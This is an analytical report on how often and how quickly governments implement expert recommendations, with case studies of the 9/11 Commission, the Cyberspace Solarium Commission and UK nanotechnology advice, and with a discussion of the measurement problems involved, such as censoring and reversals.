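The new director was weaker than the commission had wanted. The intelligence scholar Loch Johnson wrote in a review of Tama's work (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, 2012) that Congress had stripped the post of meaningful authority over budgets and staff after complaints from the Department of Defense. The law did let the director move staff between agencies, but within months, according to Zegart, the defence secretary issued a directive requiring the Pentagon's agreement to any transfer that affected its own intelligence agencies. A strict analyst would record the commission's most celebrated success as partly implemented.

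The 9/11 Commission formally closed on 21 August 2004, but its leaders kept pressing from a small private office for its recommendations to be adopted, according to Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006). In December 2005 the ten former members issued the 9/11 Public Discourse Project's *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005), in which they graded the government's progress.

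| Grade | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A− | 1 | Act vigorously against terrorist financing |
| B | 12 | Create a director of national intelligence |
| C | 9 | Build a national security workforce in the FBI |
| D | 12 | Set up a privacy and civil liberties board |
| F | 5 | Publish the total intelligence budget |
| Incomplete | 2 | Give the CIA director new missions |

The implementation rate implied by these grades depends on which grade counts as success. Within 17 months, the government had implemented 32% of the recommendations if success means a B or better, 54% if a C is enough, and 83% if a D counts as partial action. The last threshold is surely too generous. The privacy board got a D when the president had nominated two members but the Senate had confirmed neither, and the board had no staff or office and had held no meetings. However, the former members would have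 raised two of the Fs, one to a C and the other to an A, if bills then before Congress had passed.

In *9/11 Commission* (2005), published the next day, Richard Falkenrath of the Brookings Institution dismissed the report card as superficial and worth very little. Falkenrath pointed out that the former members, who had graded the inner workings of the FBI, could no longer read classified files or compel testimony. Falkenrath also asked whether the grades measured real progress or only loyalty to the commission's proposals, and considered a single letter grade for a year and a half of diplomacy with Saudi Arabia meaningless. These are fair complaints about the grades as a measure of national security. They matter less when the grades are used to measure whether the government did what the commission recommended, although even then the vaguest foreign policy items are close to ungradable. Falkenrath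 did not doubt that the commission had done very well in getting its principal recommendation enacted.

Later reviews do not give a clearer success rate. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2006), by the Congressional Research Service, assessed progress a year later but organised its findings by theme and did not give a verdict on each recommendation. *Securing America Post-9/11*, published by the Center for American Progress on the day of a House vote in 2007, discussed another bill to carry out more of the recommendations. A version of that bill became law that August.

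### Commissions after a disaster

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, tested whether disasters generally make governments more willing to act by studying all 51 national security commissions that reported between the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency in 1981 and the end of 2006. His book *Terrorism and National Security Reform* defines a commission as a temporary advisory panel, created by Congress or the executive, with at least one member from outside government. This definition excludes panels set up by standing bodies such as the National Research Council, so the results don't directly cover scientific academies.

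Tama distinguished crisis commissions, which followed a disaster or a government scandal, from agenda commissions, which were created without such an event to advance a policy goal. Tama measured each commission's influence in two ways, which Johnson describes in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues. The first was whether the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. The second came from interviews with 209 commissioners, staff and officials, who rated a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

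Crisis commissions had more influence than agenda commissions, even after controlling for other characteristics of the panels. Tama also found that commissions did better when the executive had created them and when their mandate was narrow. Tama suggests that executive commissions did better because presidents can appoint them quickly, which allows them to report before the pressure for reform fades. The 9/11 Commission is an exception to both patterns, because Congress created it and its mandate was broad. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama 2013) extends the data to January 2009.

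This is a lower bar than the auditors use. By Tama's adoption measure, a commission can succeed even if the government follows its main proposals only in part and ignores many smaller ones. Thomas Wolanin's 1975 study, which Tama summarises, was more lenient still, and found that the government acted on at least one important recommendation from roughly half of 99 commissions. Tama also counted a policy as adopted whether or not it lasted or did any good, as Erik Dahl noted in the same roundtable. Dahl considered this reasonable, because most commissions disband long before anyone can finish implementing their advice.

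Whether a proposal counts as a success can depend on the cut-off date, as the Hart-Rudman Commission shows. In early 2001 it warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a new homeland security agency. The Bush administration largely ignored the report, and a count taken on 11 September would have classed the proposal as a failure. In November 2002, within two years of the report, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security from a bill based on the commission's work. One congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

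The interviews are the weakest part of the design. Commissioners and their staff have an interest in believing that their work mattered, which would make commissions look more influential than they were. Johnson, who had worked for one of the commissions, complained that some of the most far-reaching changes are dull administrative ones that journalists and researchers miss, especially in secret agencies, which would make commissions look less influential. Neither problem obviously explains why crisis commissions scored higher than agenda commissions, unless people who served after a disaster were especially prone to exaggerate.

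A more serious difficulty is that governments act after disasters with or without a commission. To address this, Tama asked officials what would have happened without one. In 2004, after American forces found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission, largely to relieve political pressure before an election. It proposed merging the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism divisions into one national security service. The FBI's director opposed the idea, and the White House had not been considering it before the report. Within about a year the FBI had a national security branch. Officials in the FBI, the Justice Department and the administration all told Tama that the commission's report was the reason. Testimony from officials who opposed a reform, or watched colleagues oppose it, is more convincing than testimony from the commissioners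 who proposed it.

### Four explanations for the spread

The table lists the main rates. They differ in what was counted and who did the grading, but those differences are too small to explain a gap between 10% and 77%.

| Adviser | What counts as success | Who graded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, fiscal 2024 | Implemented within four years | The auditors | 70% |
| GAO, fiscal 2025 | Implemented within five years | The auditors | 77% |
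| Public Accounts Committee | Accepted and later reported as implemented | Departments | about 84% |
| 9/11 Commission | Grade of B or better after 17 months | Former members | 32% |
| Zegart's 12 studies | Any action before the attacks | Officials and study staff | 21% |
| Zegart's 12 studies | Full implementation before the attacks | Officials and study staff | 10% |

Success rates vary partly because some advisers ask for bigger changes than others. Auditors often ask for small ones. In 2020 GAO's auditors recommended that the federal disaster agency add fraud-reporting instructions to one of its guides, and the agency published the revised guide in January 2025. Many of the intelligence studies proposed moving power between agencies. Of their 340 recommendations, 94 concerned coordination, at a time when the official nominally in charge of the intelligence agencies controlled less than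 a fifth of their budget and the defence secretary controlled the rest. Russell and Benton found that even among requests from a single type of adviser, select committees, the government carried out small ones about three times as often as large ones.

Judging by the 9/11 Commission's grades, the amount of work a recommendation involves seems to matter less than how much power it would take from the people who have to approve it. Creating a director of national intelligence was about the largest change the commission proposed, and it earned a B. Publishing the total intelligence budget would have required no new agency and very little money, yet the government had not acted on it. The proposals for stronger congressional oversight of intelligence got a D because other committees kept their power over defence spending. In an auditor's recommendations, the amount of work and the loss of power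 usually go together, which may be why size is a good predictor there.

**The adviser's power to follow up.** GAO's staff check back every year, and in fiscal 2025 they sent 31 letters to the heads of departments and agencies about the recommendations they considered most important. The Public Accounts Committee can follow up through its progress reports, but a commission normally disbands. This difference fits the pattern of high and low success rates. However, the auditors with the strongest follow-up also make the most modest requests, so it is unclear from the rates alone whether follow-up or modesty is responsible.

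The British figures allow a rough estimate of how much acceptance and delivery each contribute to the gap between committees. In Russell and Benton's sample, the government accepted 40% of select committee recommendations and implemented about two-thirds of those, or about 26% of the total, compared with about 84% for the Public Accounts Committee. If departments had accepted 90% of the select committees' recommendations and implemented the same share of those they accepted, the 26% would have risen to about 59%. So more than half of the gap arises when departments decide whether to accept recommendations, before anyone could check on delivery. Follow-up after acceptance could explain at most the remainder, and some of that must be due to departments grading themselves.

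Follow-up could still influence the reply if a senior civil servant accepts a recommendation in order to avoid an unpleasant hearing. Comparing delivery rates before and after the 2010 motion might have shown how strong this effect is, but there is no earlier rate because Elston and Zhang were the first to measure delivery.

Better evidence on follow-up comes from the Robb-Silberman Commission, which had no power to follow up on its 74 proposals itself. President Bush ordered agency heads to explain how they would implement each one, and the White House homeland security adviser met them repeatedly to press for the ones they resisted. According to Tama, this pressure produced major changes that the agencies would not otherwise have made. This suggests that follow-up works when the person doing it can overrule the agency. It is much less clear whether an auditor's annual enquiry has a similar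 effect.

Advisers may also have high success rates because they drop proposals that the government would refuse, as some inquiries do after showing drafts to officials. The auditors' 80% target encourages this. The Public Accounts Committee avoids many refusals by concentrating on how departments carry out policy rather than what the policy should be. Commissions vary more, and Zegart notes that some reform efforts stick to what is politically possible, while others describe an ideal and have little chance of success.

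This is the hardest explanation to test, because it concerns recommendations that nobody published. Researchers would need the drafts and a record of why the advisers dropped each proposal. Without them, researchers can barely distinguish the effect of selection from the effect of size. A list of small requests might come from an auditor who found only small problems, or from one who found a large problem and recommended only the part of the solution that the agency would tolerate.

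**A recent disaster** can help explain why some commissions succeed when others with similar proposals do not. It cannot explain the gap between auditors and commissions, because most auditors' recommendations follow routine audits, yet their success rates are far above those for the 9/11 Commission and Zegart's 12 studies.

The history of the director of national intelligence comes closest to a direct test. Glenn Hastedt, another reviewer in the roundtable by Holsti and colleagues, points out that the idea dates back at least to a 1971 government report. Studies in the 1990s had complained that nobody was in charge of all the intelligence agencies. The proposed change was just as large in 2004, and the Pentagon was no more willing to give up control. The CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform* describes a long-running struggle over control that the attacks only intensified. But refusing had become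 politically riskier. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design*, which criticises the reorganisation as a mistake, also attributes its passage to public anger over the attacks.

But the attacks alone were not enough to produce the new law, which came more than three years later. In the meantime, a joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees investigated them and made its own proposals. According to Dahl, some of its members dissented harshly, and its recommendations attracted little public support. The 9/11 Commission was unanimous and campaigned for its proposals long after it had closed. Other commissions have followed a crisis and changed very little. The Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson appointed after the Detroit riots of 1967, sold more than two million copies of its report but produced no significant policy change, as Tama acknowledges.

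Dahl suggests that disasters most help ideas that are already in circulation, as the proposals for the new department and the new director were. Even then, not everything a commission recommends benefits. The 9/11 Commission had the highest influence score of any panel in Tama's data, yet 17 months after its report, its own members gave the government a D or an F on 17 of the 41 recommendations.

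## How long implementation takes and how often it is undone

After experts make a recommendation, it takes time for the government to reply, to decide to act, and to put the measure into operation. A later government can then undo the measure. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to devise a strategy against cyberattacks, provides an unusually full record of all of this except the reply. The commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020. By September 2024 the government had fully implemented 39 of them (48%), but in October 2025 only 29 (35%) still counted as fully implemented.

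One of the 82 recommendations was to create a national cyber director in the White House. *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2022) recounts that Congress created the post in January 2021 through the annual defence act. The Senate confirmed the first director, Chris Inglis, that June, and Congress provided $21 million for salaries and expenses in November. *2023 Annual Report on Implementation* (2023), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the office as having reached full operating capacity by September 2023. The lag could therefore defensibly be put at 10 months (to the law), 15 (to the first director), 20 (to the first substantial money) or at most 42 (to full operation).

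The three waits do not always come in that order. In September 2014 an Australian parliamentary committee published *Pivot North*, a report on developing northern Australia. The government announced funding for several of its proposals in June 2015 but did not formally reply until October 2017. Dating the government's decision from its reply would therefore place it more than two years too late.

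### How late governments reply

Legislatures usually set a deadline only for the government's reply. British departments should aim to reply to select committees within two months. Canada's House of Commons allows 120 days if the committee asks for a response. In 1987, the Australian government promised to reply to House of Representatives committees within three months. In September 2010, the House extended this to six months and required ministers who missed the deadline to explain the delay.

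Brennan, in *Analysing Government Responses to Committee Reports*, checked how often Australian governments met their deadlines for replying to committee reports. Twice a year the Speaker of the House publishes a list of overdue replies and those received in the previous six months. The mid-2017 list had 40 reports whose deadline had passed without a reply, 24 that had received a late reply and eight that had received one on time. Brennan puts the share answered on time at 11% that year, and never higher than 19% between 2008 and 2017.

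Those percentages somewhat understate how often the government replied on time, because an overdue report appears on every list until the government answers it, while an on-time reply appears only once. On the mid-year lists for 2011 to 2017, 40 of the 147 replies that arrived, or 27%, were on time. That figure is too high because it leaves out reports that never get a reply. The true share is probably between 27% and the 9% that Brennan's method gives for the same years.

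On the lists for 2008 to 2010, when the deadline was three months, only three of 76 replies were on time. The later improvement does not necessarily mean that ministers replied faster, because the new deadline allowed replies that took five months.

Brennan also compared the House with the lower house of New South Wales, an Australian state whose government has the same six-month deadline. The comparison covers policy inquiries by standing committees in one recent parliament of each.

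| | House of Representatives | New South Wales Legislative Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 22 | 16 |
| Reports answered | 13 | 16 |
| Average wait for a reply | 676 days | 196 days |
| Longest wait for a reply | 888 days | 224 days |
| Recommendations accepted, in full or in part | 15% | 53% |

In New South Wales the average reply was about two weeks late, but every committee got one. The state government used the ambiguous labels "noted" and "agreed in principle" for about 40% of recommendations, compared with 58% of those the federal government answered, so vaguer answers don't explain its better response rate. Brennan suggests that the federal government may not see House committees as important to policy, though the state's committees may also have made easier requests. The comparison shows that a government can reply to every report within eight months, but it covers too few reports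 to show why the two governments differed.

A late reply may also settle very little. In June 2013 a House committee made 11 recommendations about crimes at sea, after an inquest into a passenger's death on a cruise ship. The government took 16 months to reply and fully agreed to two. Dissatisfied, the committee held a second inquiry into the reply itself and asked for an answer within six months. The government took about 15 months and did not change its position. The committee had originally recommended a law requiring cruise operators to give passengers certain information. The government preferred a voluntary agreement, which the committee accepted on condition that ministers report on its progress by the end of 2015. The second reply, in September 2016, made no commitment to report, and more than three years after its first report the committee still did not know whether the agreement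 was making progress.

### The Solarium Commission's grades

The Solarium Commission's record covers the longer waits, both for a decision on its recommendations and for a working measure. Congress required an annual review of progress on them, and since 2021 the reviewers have graded each recommendation on the same five-step scale.

"Implemented" means Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order, or someone has taken "other definitive action". A recommendation is "nearing implementation" if the government has partly carried it out, or if it is in a bill or draft order with a clear path to approval. "On track" covers proposals that Congress or the administration is considering, and those with measurable signs of progress. "Progress limited" means nobody has rejected the idea, but there is no bill and no known policy action. The lowest grade, "significant barriers", is for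 proposals that the reviewers expect to advance only if a crisis revives them.

The table shows the share of the original 82 recommendations that received each grade, using figures for all five years from *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025).

| Assessment | Months since the report | Implemented | Nearing | On track | Limited | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 17 | 18 (22%) | 11 | 36 | 13 | 4 |
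| September 2022 | 30 | 25 (30%) | 23 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| September 2023 | 42 | 33 (40%) | 23 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| September 2024 | 54 | 39 (48%) | 26 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| October 2025 | 67 | 29 (35%) | 28 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The commission had advantages that few advisers have. Some of its members sat in Congress, and by July 2020 its staff had drafted 54 legislative proposals for lawmakers. The defence act that created the cyber director also included provisions from two dozen other recommendations. Events helped too. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, senior director Robert Morgus told a webinar in August 2021 that the commission had at first seen itself as a non-crisis commission, but that the growing number and severity of attacks had turned it into something closer to a crisis one. Tama's research on earlier commissions suggests that this change should have increased its influence.

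A recommendation can get the top grade before it is fully carried out. In 2022 Ma and Montgomery explained that they also gave this grade when the executive branch had begun work towards a goal, or when there were definite signs that it soon would. The grade therefore often marks the end of the second wait rather than the third. For example, the commission had asked for a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and Congress passed one for critical infrastructure in 2022. The recommendation counts as fully implemented, but in October 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal agency for civilian cyber defence, was still writing the rules to put the duty into effect.

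The same 2021 defence act also required the administration to plan how to restore essential parts of the economy after a major cyberattack or other disaster. The administration's report arrived late, in August 2023, and contained little of the substance Congress had asked for, concluding that existing emergency plans were enough. The reviewers graded implementation as partial.

The count also treats related recommendations as separate successes. The commission asked for a new national cyber strategy, a strategy for signalling to adversaries, and a public statement of how the United States would respond to attacks. *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) credited all three mainly to the national strategy of March 2023. Montgomery told reporters that year that three or four of the ten most important recommendations were still not done, according to Nextgov's *As elections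 loom, key US cyber policy goals still unfinished* (2024).

The people who grade the government have a stake in the result. The commission closed by law at the end of 2021, and its members continued the work through CSC 2.0. According to CSC 2.0's *Mission and History*, the project belongs to FDD, and Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, runs it. Former commissioners advise on its research. The reviewers might grade generously to show progress, or harshly to persuade Congress to restore money. The 2025 assessment begins with requests to the administration and Congress, several of them for restored funds and staff. But most of the grades rest on public laws, orders and budgets, which outsiders can check.

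The 2025 assessment repeats the previous year's statement that more than three-quarters of the commission's full list of 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, were implemented or nearly so. But its own counts give 79, or 68%. A version reissued in February 2026, Ma's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025), keeps the same figures.

### Why unfinished recommendations distort the average

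In September 2024, 43 of the 82 recommendations were still not fully implemented. Each had already taken at least 54 months. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event occurred, so only the minimum wait is known.

Leaving out the censored cases shortens the average lag, most of all in the early years. If we date each success to the assessment that first recorded it, and assume that no recommendation lost the top grade before 2025, the average lag of the completed recommendations was 17 months in August 2021, 21 a year later, then 26, and 30 by September 2024. The early averages could include only fast successes, and slower ones were added as the government finished them, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the government slowed down.

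The 30-month average is still too low because it leaves out the 43 unfinished recommendations. If the government had finished them the day after the 2024 assessment, the average would have risen to about 43 months. Brennan's 676-day average has the same flaw, because it covers only the 13 reports with replies. If replies to the other nine arrived after an average of 1,000 days, the average for all 22 would be 809 days.

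Calculating an average lag also assumes that every recommendation will eventually be implemented. The commission asked each chamber of Congress to create a single committee for cybersecurity, and five years later Congress had shown no interest in doing so. Congress may have rejected the recommendation rather than delayed it, in which case there is no lag to include in the average.

The median lag is the time the government takes to implement half of the recommendations, or 41 of 82. It avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest ones take. The government had fully implemented 39 after 54 months, but the number then fell, so the median lag is longer than that, if the government ever reaches 41. If recommendations nearing implementation also count, the total was 48 by September 2022 and the median lag is between 17 and 30 months. The strict definition therefore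 makes the median lag at least 80% longer than the lenient one.

Implementation rates are harder to compare when the recommendations differ in age. The auditor general of New Brunswick, a Canadian province, reported in *Status of the Implementation of Performance Report Recommendations* (2025) that public bodies had implemented all of the auditor's recommendations from 2021, 83% of those from 2022 and 32% of those from 2023. Age and subject both affect this comparison, because the newest recommendations had had the least time to be implemented and most of the unimplemented ones concerned the response to the COVID-19 pandemic.

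The standard method for mixed ages, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, divides the time since publication into periods. For each period, the analyst takes the recommendations that were still waiting at the start and that someone followed to the end, and works out what share of them the government implemented. Multiplying the remaining shares together gives the chance that a recommendation is still waiting:

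share still waiting = (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>3</sub>/*n*<sub>3</sub>) × …

Here *n* is the number of recommendations waiting at the start of a period and *d* is the number implemented during it. A two-year-old recommendation counts in the first two years and then drops out, instead of counting as a failure in the third.

The government implemented 18 of 82 Solarium Commission recommendations in the first period, then seven of the remaining 64, eight of 57 and six of 49. The formula gives 52% not yet implemented, which equals the simple proportion, 43 of 82, because all the recommendations have the same age and the reviewers followed every one. After the first period, the government completed between 11% and 14% of the remaining recommendations in each period of about a year, so the implementation rate did not keep falling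 as the recommendations aged, at least up to 2024.

The method works only if the recommendations that drop out would have been implemented at about the same rate as those the analyst keeps following. That assumption is doubtful in New Brunswick, because the most recent group of recommendations was largely about the pandemic. A tracker that stopped following recommendations with no real chance of being implemented would violate the assumption more seriously, and would make the government look more responsive than it was.

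### What undid measures in 2025

The number of fully implemented Solarium recommendations fell by ten, from 39, between the 2024 and 2025 assessments. Ma and Montgomery write that nearly a quarter of them lost that status, but ten of 39 is slightly more than a quarter. More than ten may have lost it, because any recommendations the government newly completed that year would have offset some of the losses.

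The reviewers moved one recommendation, concerning a bureau for cyber diplomacy at the State Department, from full to partial implementation because cuts to money and staff threatened the bureau's work. The department set up the bureau in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Its first head, Nathaniel Fick, left on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio proposed a reorganisation that would lower the bureau's rank, and by October Trump had not nominated a successor to Fick.

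The government closed another office outright. The commission had recommended strengthening the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which was meant to combine the intelligence agencies' information about cyberattacks. The Biden administration re-established it in fiscal 2022, and the 2024 assessment gave the recommendation the top grade. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that the centre would close as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by 40%. The closure also ended monthly classified briefings for the companies that run critical infrastructure.

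Help for other countries' cyber defences lost much of its funding. Ma and Montgomery had graded this recommendation as fully implemented in 2024, partly because Congress had created a dedicated fund and put $50 million into it. In March 2025 Rubio announced the cancellation of 83% of the contracts of the US foreign aid agency, including more than $175 million in cyber-related assistance. One cancelled contract, worth $95 million, had helped train cybersecurity staff across Eastern Europe. Some aid continued through the State Department's bureau.

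Passing a law did not prevent these losses. The bureau had its own statute, and the reviewers had attributed the intelligence centre to legislation as well as funding. CISA also has a legal basis, but it had lost nearly a third of its staff by October 2025. The measures that fared better were often legal powers or duties that need little money. CISA can still issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable systems, a power granted in the 2021 defence act that it has used to contact more than 3,000 organisations. The post of national cyber director also survived, and the Senate confirmed a third director in August 2025. It is plausible, though untested, that a new administration has more opportunities to weaken an office that depends on yearly budgets than a power that already exists in law.

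Measures that rest only on a presidential order can disappear even faster. In the last days of his term, President Joe Biden ordered federal software suppliers to submit evidence that they had developed their products securely. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025, less than five months later.

Congress stopped some of the proposed cuts. The administration wanted to cut $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the government's security guidance, but the appropriations committees of both chambers rejected this and proposed an increase. By then the institute had already dismissed about 500 people. For CISA, the administration asked for a cut of nearly 17% and a House committee approved one of 5%. Congress had not finished the budget when the assessment came out, so some of the cuts it describes were still proposals.

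Unlike these public reversals, some are not announced and may go unnoticed unless someone checks. In 2015 an Australian parliamentary committee discovered that the Treasury had stopped implementing a recommendation it had accepted, without telling the auditor or the committee concerned. Brennan quotes the parliamentary committee's complaint that the change "should not have to be discovered by a follow-up inquiry".

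### Ever implemented and still in force

Because of cases like these, a record of past advice needs to include both the share of recommendations the government has ever implemented and the share still in force. By October 2025, the government had implemented at least 48% of the original Solarium recommendations, and 35% were still in force. The 48% alone would lead readers to overestimate current protection, while the 35% alone would not show whether the government had been slow to act or had reversed its actions, problems that call for different remedies.

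The government had fully implemented 36.2% of the commission's full list of 116 recommendations in the 2023 assessment, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. The share rose to 44.8% a year later, then fell back to 36.2% in 2025. A single year's figure can mislead, because the same percentage appeared during steady progress and again after a sharp reversal.

Many published implementation rates don't account for later reversals. GAO, for example, still counts a measure as a success in its four-year and five-year rates if the agency later abandons it, because GAO has already closed the recommendation.

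The size of the Solarium reversal depends on what counts as a loss. A recommendation that falls from full to partial implementation is still partly in place. If the top two grades both count as success, the total fell from 65 to 57, a drop of 12% rather than 26%. That total is closer to a count of full or partial implementation, but it is inexact because the second grade also includes bills that Congress has yet to pass.

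The ten losses are much closer to one event than to ten independent ones. The number of implemented recommendations rose at each of the three assessments after the first, and the whole net loss came in the period when the presidency changed hands. The losses average about eight per 100 implemented recommendations per year, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a steady annual risk. They show that a new administration can undo a quarter of a commission's completed work within a year, but give little idea of how often that happens. The previous change of party, in January 2021, adds little evidence because the government had implemented few of the recommendations by then.

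How long a measure lasts matters as much as whether it is in place on a particular date. The commission recommended a cyber bureau in the State Department with a Senate-confirmed head. In the 67 months between the commission's report and the 2025 assessment, the bureau existed for about 42 months and had a confirmed head for about 28. The reviewers gave the recommendation the top grade in 2024, but it was not fully in effect for more than half of the 67 months.

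## Nanotechnology and synthetic biology: advice given before harm was seen

Cyberattacks had already done serious damage when the Solarium Commission reported. But experts on newer technologies often advise governments before anyone has been hurt, when ministers can reject the advice at little political risk. There is little evidence on how often governments follow such advice. The closest figure from British select committees is the 31% implementation rate for agenda-setting reports, which is based on only 32 recommendations.

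A British report on nanotechnology in 2004 and an American report on synthetic biology in 2010 gave advice before harm was seen, and each government's response was later reviewed. Both governments issued guidance more readily than they funded safety research or created new legal duties.

### What the academies asked for in 2004

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of materials at sizes below about 100 nanometres, or one ten-thousandth of a millimetre. Substances can behave differently at this scale. Gold is inert in bulk, for example, but gold nanoparticles speed up chemical reactions. A substance that is harmless in bulk might therefore be toxic as a nanoparticle.

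The British government commissioned a study of nanotechnology in June 2003 (Sainsbury, 2005). The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published it in July 2004 and concluded that many uses of nanotechnology posed no new health or safety risks. They were concerned about manufactured particles and tubes that are free to enter the lungs or the environment, rather than fixed inside a product such as a tennis racket. They singled out carbon nanotubes, which are shaped like asbestos fibres.

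The academies made 21 recommendations. The most expensive was a research centre to study how toxic nanoparticles are, how people come into contact with them and whether they build up in living things. They estimated it would cost £5–6 million a year for ten years. They also wanted factories and laboratories to treat nanoparticles as hazardous, and they wanted a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. They argued that regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance and that ingredient lists should identify nanoparticles.

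The government replied in February 2005, rejecting a moratorium but agreeing to keep exposure low while the risks were uncertain. It promised "an immediate programme of research" and expected substantial progress within two years. It set up a Nanotechnology Research Coordination Group of officials and research funders instead of the centre, and agreed to independent reviews of its progress in 2007 and 2010.

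### The review after two years

The first review was the Council for Science and Technology's *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007). The council is the government's senior advisory body on science, and David King, one of its two chairs at the time, was also the government's chief scientific adviser. The review also had ties to the academies, which had nominated two members of the group that carried it out. The table lists the main requests, the government's replies and the council's findings.

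| Request in 2004 | Reply in 2005 | Status in March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Research centre on toxicity and exposure | A research programme, but no centre | About £3 million spent in five years, with no directed programme |
| Treat nanoparticles as hazardous at work and keep them out of waste | Agreed to take precautions | Safety regulator active and exposure thought to be very low |
| Ban free nanoparticles in land clean-up until proven safe | Agreed to hold back, without a ban | No known releases |
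| Close gaps in regulation | Departments would review their rules | Reviews finished, gaps still open |
| Give regulators and the public safety information | Voluntary disclosure preferred | Reporting scheme open, with three submissions in its first quarter |
| Better measurement and standards | Agreed | Nearly £10 million for measurement, and Britain leading international work |

The council did not grade the 21 items. From its comments, it seems to have been broadly satisfied with eight, seen mixed or unfinished progress on seven, and been dissatisfied with four. It found that the government had made no commitments of its own on the other two. The success rate is 38% if only the satisfactory items count and 71% if the mixed ones do too. Neither figure is very informative, because the research centre, with a proposed budget of at least £50 million, counts the same as a request to keep watch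 for future technologies.

The council also judged the government against its own commitments rather than against what the academies had requested. It credited the government with persuading industry not to release nanoparticles for land clean-up, although the academies had asked for a prohibition. The weaker measure seems to have worked, since the Environment Agency knew of no releases, but a company that did release nanoparticles would have broken no rule. The council similarly found that the government had met its commitment on safety data, but was concerned that only three organisations had submitted any.

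In one case, the Council for Science and Technology criticized the government for doing what the academies had recommended. The academies had suggested that the research councils, which distribute public money for science, use their normal grant competitions to fund work on assessing a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. The government agreed. Two years later the Council found that little had happened and called the competitions an inadequate way to fund the work.

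### Why the research money did not arrive

The £3 million for toxicology and for health and environmental effects was spent over five years, some of them before the academies' report. Even if all of it had been spent after the report came out in July 2004, it would have come to about £1.2 million a year, at most a quarter of what the academies wanted for their centre. The trade department was putting £90 million over six years, or £15 million a year, into bringing nanotechnology to market.

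Nobody seriously disputed what research was needed. The coordination group had published 19 research objectives, but it had no money to award and relied mainly on grant competitions in which scientists propose their own projects. Basic toxicity tests matter to regulators but are seldom original enough to win these competitions, and the projects scientists wanted to do were not always the ones public safety required. The Council for Science and Technology wanted a single body with the power to allocate money across government. It did not mainly blame individual departments. The environment department had even exempted nanotechnology from a freeze on its research spending, although the sum involved was only £250,000 in 2005–06.

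The lack of research also delayed regulation. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), a joint submission to the review by the two academies, pointed out that regulators could not tell whether existing rules were adequate until the gaps in knowledge were filled. A review for the environment department had also found that the government could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm. A government that waits for evidence but does not pay for the research can therefore put off regulation indefinitely without ever rejecting the case for it.

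Research on measurement went much better. Funders spent nearly £10 million on it, enough for the council to conclude that demand from industry could now drive most further progress. Companies need to measure their materials to make and sell them, whereas a toxicity test may force them to give up a product. That difference probably helps explain why measurement research advanced and toxicity research did not, although the council attributed the failure to how the research was funded.

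Progress on workplace exposure is harder to verify. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, had commissioned studies, published guidance and joined European research projects. It told the council that companies and universities were acting responsibly and that exposure was extremely low at current levels of production. However, no instrument was yet suitable for routinely monitoring free manufactured nanoparticles in workplaces, so the regulator's judgement must have rested largely on what it knew of working practices. Thomas Swan, a manufacturer of carbon nanotubes, was storing its waste securely until the government told it how to dispose of it.

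Britain had meanwhile founded and was chairing the international standards committee on nanotechnology. But the medicines regulator had withdrawn from the British standards committee, a small reversal of what the government had told the academies in 2005.

### The same requests, again

The Royal Society's *Initial response to CST's review of Government's progress on nanotechnologies* (2007) repeated the academies' call for earmarked research money. In November 2008 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body of experts, made similar requests. It wanted the research councils to lead a larger, more directed programme, and companies to be legally required to report the nanomaterials they used and any reasonable suspicion that a material was dangerous.

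In its reply, the UK Government (2009) reported more research. The Medical Research Council had awarded £3 million for nanotoxicology since 2007, as much as the whole government had spent on such risks in the five years before the review. The health department was providing £1.25 million, and a new national centre would start work in late 2009 on how nanoparticles enter and move through the body. The centre was a narrower version of what the academies had requested five years earlier. It is difficult to say how close total spending came to £5–6 million a year, because the amounts in the reply cover different periods and some include American or industry money. The government still thought its coordination group was best placed to direct research, but said it would consider central management.

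Some of the research led to action. In 2008 scientists at the University of Edinburgh found that certain carbon nanotubes, injected into the abdomens of mice, caused reactions similar to those caused by some asbestos fibres. The study did not show that people would develop the same diseases, but in spring 2009 the Health and Safety Executive issued specific guidance recommending a high level of control. Testing the academies' concern that nanotubes might act like asbestos took about four years, and turning the result into advice for employers took about another year.

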